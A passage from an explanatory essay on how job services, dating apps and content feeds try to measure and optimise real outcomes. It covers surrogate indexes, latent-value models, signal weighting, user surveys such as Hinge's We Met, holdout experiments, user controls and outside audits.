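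Le Barbanchon and colleagues looked for displacement in Sweden and found little evidence of it. Recommended vacancies received 2% more applications, but firms with more of these vacancies did not hire detectably more people. From November 2021 the researchers also withheld recommendations in randomly selected local labour markets. Firms' employment did not differ significantly between the markets with and without recommendations, but the estimate was too imprecise to detect a change as small as 0.7%. The extra people in work may therefore have added to total employment or taken jobs that others would have got.

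If the main Swedish estimate is right, recommendations helped about 490 of the roughly 123,000 registered users assigned to see them find some work. That is a worthwhile gain from a service that costs very little to run, although the number of applications to recommended jobs made the service look far more effective than it was. To find out whether total employment in Sweden also rose by 490, the employment service would have to give recommendations to nearly everyone in some local labour markets and nobody in others, for long enough to detect a change.

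## Can a platform optimise something closer to the goal?

Public employment services can check their recommendations against official records of who works where. Dating apps and feeds have no comparable records of who is dating whom or who enjoyed their evening, so they have to forecast the outcome from early results, infer it from several actions at once, or ask users. The usefulness of each method depends on whether it observes the goal at all, which users it covers, how long it takes, and whether someone could improve the measured figure without improving the outcome.

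### Early results in place of late ones

A surrogate is an early measure that a company uses in place of a later outcome to judge whether a change worked. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) restates his conditions: the change must affect the later outcome only through the early measures, and researchers must be able to work out how those measures affect that outcome.

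Suppose a dating app adds a feature that suggests topics to matched users.

| Per 1,000 users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 100 | 120 |
| Meetings, as forecast from conversations | 30 | 36 |
| Actual meetings | 30 | 24 |

Meetings fall by a fifth, because some pairs now enjoy chatting so much that they never meet. A team that saw only the conversations would expect meetings to rise by a fifth. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox. Prentice's condition fails because the feature affects meetings in a way that the number of conversations doesn't capture. The team couldn't have predicted the fall from the app's old data, even if users with more conversations had always gone on more dates.

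The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index. The company uses data on past users to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. It then applies the model to both groups in a new test, and the difference between their average forecasts is the estimated effect. In the example, suppose pairs swapped 50 phone numbers per 1,000 users before the change and 40 after it, and three in five swaps led to a meeting both times. An index based on swaps would correctly forecast 24 meetings per 1,000 users after the change.

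With more measures, a company is less likely to miss a change's effect on the outcome, but it can't be sure it has included enough. The index can also include measures that correlate with the outcome without causing it. People with a lot of free time may both chat more and date more, and a model trained on their data would give weight to chatting even if it didn't lead to dates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements the music service Pandora played. Forecasts from users' ordinary behaviour were often biased, and some predicted an effect in the wrong direction. An index may also work for some users and not others. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score an existing proxy's reliability and find the groups for which it fails.

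At Netflix, Zhang and colleagues checked a simple index against 200 of the company's past tests of personalisation algorithms, which covered 1,098 new versions. They used the first 14 days of each test to forecast the effect over 63 days, and report that the forecast led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Even a forecast of "no clear effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was inconclusive. The forecasts were inconclusive about 86.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more often than the full results, so the two can't have agreed more than about 92.5% of the time, which is below the reported 95%.

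The results for launch decisions are more useful. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days. The forecast identified 65% of all the versions with such a gain, and none of the versions it favoured did significant harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing about a third of the good changes is acceptable because Netflix could make up for it by running about 53% more tests, and shorter tests leave room for far more than that.

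However, the forecast used the first 14 days of a measure to predict the same measure's daily average over all 63 days. The check could not detect effects that appear after two months, or show whether members valued what they watched. A similar check at Tinder would use two weeks of Sparks to forecast two months of Sparks, which would not help predict dates.

Netflix later used 123 past tests to build a new proxy from several measures. It had computed this proxy for 257 tests by the time *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) appeared. Learning from past tests avoids the problem of free time, because users are assigned to versions at random. But one group can still contain keener users by chance. Its early and late figures will then both be high, so the two will rise and fall together across many tests even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split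 each test's users at random, then compare the early results from one half with the late results from the other.

Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who met for a day to discuss these methods. Most thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, though they acknowledged little systematic public evidence for this. Changes to the quality of content were one exception. When Facebook began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them, time on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

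The experts also described how a team could game a surrogate. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise activity that day but do little for activity on day 60.

The long-term outcome in most of this work is a business measure, such as the number of daily users. By that measure, a couple who leave a dating app together count as two lost users. To build a surrogate for relationships, a company would need to follow at least one group of users for a year or more and record their relationships. It could then judge each new change within weeks, but it would have to repeat the long study from time to time to check that the surrogate still predicted relationships.

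### Treating value as something hidden

A company can instead treat value as a hidden variable and estimate it from everything a user does. In 2021 Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter's notifications about tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. They assumed that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and that the user's actions are evidence of which is true. Their method has four steps:

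1. Choose one action, the anchor, whose meaning is clear. They used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.
2. Draw a diagram of which actions depend on which. For example, people have to open a tweet before they can reply to it.
3. Estimate how often people open notifications that they value and notifications that they don't.
4. Use the anchor to work out what the other actions imply. If people who retweet hardly ever press "See less often", a retweet is strong evidence of value.

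The model estimates the probability that the user valued the notification, given everything they did, and a ranking could use that probability as its target. The model started from a 50% chance for every notification. A click raised this to 65%, staying on the tweet for more than six seconds to 80%, and a reply to 93%.

An earlier version assumed that whether a user pressed the button depended only on the notification's value to them and whether they had seen it in the app. This gave the absurd result that most actions lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the notification, because people often open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. The final version allows for this. Its narrower assumption is that, once someone has pressed the button, whether they opened the notification first gives no further evidence about its value.

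The third step is the weakest. Milli and colleagues estimated how people treat notifications they value by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that this difference in value fully explained why people responded differently to the two groups.

Suppose people click on 10% of random notifications and 30% of chosen ones. If nobody values the random ones, the click rate for notifications users don't value is 10%. If users value half of the chosen ones, they must click on 50% of those for the average to reach 30%. A click then implies a 50 / (50 + 10) = 83% chance that the user valued the notification. Now suppose the algorithm learns to choose catchier tweets that are no more valuable, and clicks on chosen notifications rise to 40%. The same calculation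 now gives 88%. The better the old algorithm was at attracting clicks on notifications users don't value, the more strongly a click seems to indicate value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the estimate as rough.

The 93% for replies is also doubtful, since the later study of values on X found almost no relation between users' values and the posts they replied to. The anchor detects only dissatisfaction that people want to act on, and someone who replies in anger may not press "See less often" because they want the argument.

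Milli and colleagues checked whether the results were plausible, for instance whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and user complaints, but did not do so in this study. A dating app could find a better anchor than a button, because it could ask people who have met whether they want to see each other again. But few matches lead to a meeting, and the app would still have to estimate how people behave with matches they don't value.

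### How much weight each signal should get

Most feeds use a simpler method, adding up predicted actions with a weight for each. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, examine how to set the weights. They consider three properties of an action:

- how much more often people do it with things they value (closeness to value)
- how hard it is for creators to induce without making anything better (resistance to manipulation)
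- how much the predictions of it vary because of limited data (noise)

In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed. The best weight for the user on each action is proportional to how close that action is to value, divided by the variance of its predictions. With invented numbers, the same formula can illustrate how a dating app might weight its predictions of likes and of reports of a good date.

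| Data on dates | Action | Closeness to value | Variance | Closeness divided by variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reports | Like | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 83% |
| Few reports | Good date | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 17% |
| Ten times as many reports | Like | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 33% |
| Ten times as many reports | Good date | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 67% |

When the app has few reports, it should give likes most of the weight, even though a good date is three times as close to what users value. Likes are common enough for the app to predict precisely, but its predictions of good dates are mostly noise. A company that ranks mainly by likes may therefore be making sensible use of its data. With ten times as many reports, the same formula gives good dates more weight than likes.

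In this model, resistance to manipulation does not affect which weights are best for the user. Both creators face the same costs, so they put the same effort into manipulation and neither gains an advantage. The creators would still prefer weights on actions that are hard to manipulate, because the effort they spend on manipulation is wasted. The three properties can conflict, since the action closest to value may be too rare to predict well, and one that is easy to predict may be easy to manipulate.

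The result for users depends on the creators being equally matched. On a dating app, a scammer with a chatbot can produce prompt, friendly replies far more easily than an honest user can, so their efforts would not cancel out. Daniel would then have good reason to want the app to give replies less weight.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed value, and rated the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. By this standard, weights that allowed for noise produced more value than weights based on correlation alone or the weights Facebook had used. The weights that allowed for noise also favoured links with less misinformation and from better sources, although the formula was not designed to do this. The test is good evidence that noise matters. But it was a simulation on past data and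 measured value using reactions, so it is weak evidence that users would have been happier.

### Asking people about their dates

Of the measures that large dating apps are known to use, Hinge's We Met survey, which asks users about their first dates, is the closest to the goal. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date* reports that Hinge asks four days after a pair swaps numbers, because it had found that this is when pairs meet on average. The survey has two yes-or-no questions, and users who haven't been on the date yet can report it later.

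Hinge's managers say they judge the app mainly by dates. Justin McLeod told Fortune (2022) that the company's "North Star" became whether matches went on dates and how well those dates went, and that Hinge wasn't interested in features that didn't improve this. Hinge (2024), a book about the company's working methods, makes the same claim. Hinge can also link dates to particular likes. Hinge (2025) reports that likes on written prompts were 47% more likely to lead to a date than likes on photographs, though this may be because people who respond to what someone has written are keener.

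It is less clear that Hinge's ranking optimises for dates. Hinge says it takes a "no" in We Met into account in later recommendations, but its general explanation of how it recommends people describes learning from likes and matches and doesn't mention dates. Hinge's *Evolving Together* (2025) again gives a result for matches, but none for dates, when it reports on the new algorithm. Hinge has not published an experiment showing that We Met answers improve its recommendations.

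It has not published a response rate either. Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. Those figures depend on who answered. The survey would show 72% even if only half of all first dates left people wanting a second, provided those people were about 2.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The survey could also undercount good dates, because the question appears when people open the app, and a couple who get on so well that they delete the app within four days may never see the question.

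Response rates to online surveys can be very low. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's survey system, gives an average of 0.75%, compared with 4.4% for postal surveys. A short question inside an app people are already using should get a higher response rate than an emailed one, but outsiders can't judge this unless Hinge publishes its rate.

Hinge asks both people whether they met, which gives it an unusual way to check for bias from missing answers. If only one person answers, Hinge still learns whether the pair met. It could compare these pairs with pairs in which both answered to see whether people who don't answer are less likely to have gone on the date. This wouldn't work when neither person answers, so Hinge could also pay a small random sample of silent users to reply.

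We Met covers only people who swap numbers on the app and later return to it, and what it measures is still far from a lasting relationship. Users would probably find it hard to game, since their answers are private and a false one would only worsen their own recommendations. The company could more easily mislead itself, for instance if a redesign made the question more visible to people who had just enjoyed a date.

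### Training a feed on survey answers

Platforms with feeds can ask users about an item seconds after they see it, so they can collect far more answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of seven platforms at a workshop already used such surveys in their rankings. They survey a small sample of users, train a model to predict the answers, and use its predictions for everyone.

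Facebook ranks Reels, its short videos, partly by how well it predicts they will match a viewer's interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate from one to five how well a video matches their interests. Facebook collects thousands of these ratings a day. A small model learns to predict the ratings, partly from the main system's predictions of likes and other actions. Videos with a high predicted rating get a "modest boost", and those with a low one move down.

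When Facebook's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

The rise in engagement shows that Facebook could move closer to what users said they wanted without people using the app less. It also shows that the old ranking was getting less engagement than it could have. The survey ratings are weaker evidence that users benefited, because the model was trained to predict answers to the same survey question. That question is also about a single video, so the answers can't show whether people watched for longer than they wanted.

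Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, but reports neither the response rate nor the size of the correction. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe TikTok's method in *USM*. A second model estimates each user's chance of answering, and TikTok weights each answer by one divided by that chance. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding therefore counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

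The correction improved TikTok's predictions most clearly among people who seldom answer surveys. For the quarter of responses that had been least likely, the model's chance of picking out the disliked video from a pair, one disliked and one not, rose from 71% to 86%. After TikTok launched its survey-based ranking, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These are useful checks because they measure what users chose to do, not how they answered more surveys. One improvement to the model also raised long-term retention, but by only 0.01%.

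Weighting can't correct for everything. If two people are identical in the model's data and only the happier one answers, weighting will treat the happier one as typical of both. Weighting also can't represent people who never answer. Yu and colleagues add that some users may answer at random to get rid of the question.

Predicting the answers is also difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is still enough to help. If the errors follow a bell curve, the video with the best predicted answer out of 100 would be about half a standard deviation better than average.

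Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" noticeably differently, and that most people give four or five on a five-point scale. A company can choose the question that suits its purposes. Former Facebook employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

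### Limiting how hard a proxy is pushed

A platform can also reduce the harm from a poor proxy by limiting it, without finding a better one. CoupLink, for example, tried a cap on expected matches. Setting a limit requires some idea of where the proxy goes wrong, but the platform doesn't have to observe the goal. The limit takes effect at once and covers every user.

Facebook's reduced reliance on predicted comments and shares for political posts is another, and two other platforms at the workshop had special rules for civic or health posts. YouTube provides better evidence of how a limit affects viewing time. When it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or like tabloid stories, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of the comparison group.

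This shows that a limit can make up for the viewing time it loses, but viewing time is not the goal. No platform has published the more direct test, which is to rank by the same proxy at several strengths.

### Keeping some users on the old version

YouTube would have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had stopped after three weeks. To catch slow effects, companies keep a holdout group of users on an older or different version for months or years. Facebook gave one such group a ranking with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

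A company can also survey holdout groups about their wellbeing. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had its new ranking by "meaningful social interactions" and some of whom had kept the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in wellbeing between the two groups. In another test that year, the new ranking raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%.

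These comparisons were missing from that summer's surveys, in which many people felt that their feeds had got worse. The comparisons suggest that the new ranking did not directly make users less satisfied. But publishers and political parties had changed what they posted, and people in the holdout group saw those posts too. If the ranking made everyone's feed angrier by changing what was posted, comparing the groups could not detect it.

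During a long test, engineers have to maintain two versions, and one group may be stuck with the worse one. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for years are not typical. Even so, their experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are enough to check whether a surrogate works.

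To test whether its matching algorithm leads to relationships, a dating company would have to set aside whole cities as a control group and contact users after they had left the platform. No dating company has published a holdout test that tracked whether its users formed relationships.

### Letting users choose

Users can correct a ranking themselves if the platform gives them a way to do so, such as a "see less" button. There is fairly good evidence that this feedback is useful. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users rated as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Meta also notes that some people like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it, a conflict that a ranking based on likes alone would miss.

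The main weakness of controls is that few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use controls other than following accounts. The rest may still be dissatisfied. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

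People also use controls against each other, for instance by reporting a rival's posts. Some platforms therefore limit how much one person's reports count. The risk is greater on a dating app, where a false report could make someone lose all their matches.

### Audits by outsiders

An outside audit can measure what a company does not want to measure or publish. The study that asked Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds had no help from Twitter.

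Audits can also provide evidence against popular remedies. In experiments around the 2020 election, roughly chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the ordinary rankings included checks on quality. Requiring chronological feeds would have removed those checks along with the ranking by engagement.

There is little evidence that audits lead companies to improve their rankings. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that making a ranking more transparent affects whether users stay. Nobody has published an experiment on whether audits make users better off.

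Dating apps are harder to audit than feeds because most of what matters happens between two people off the app. The outside researchers who tested new rankings on CoupLink, SweetRing and the American app all needed the company's cooperation. An auditor with a company's list of former members could contact a random sample, including people who deleted the app too soon to see a survey like We Met, and ask whether they left because they had found a partner or because they had given up.
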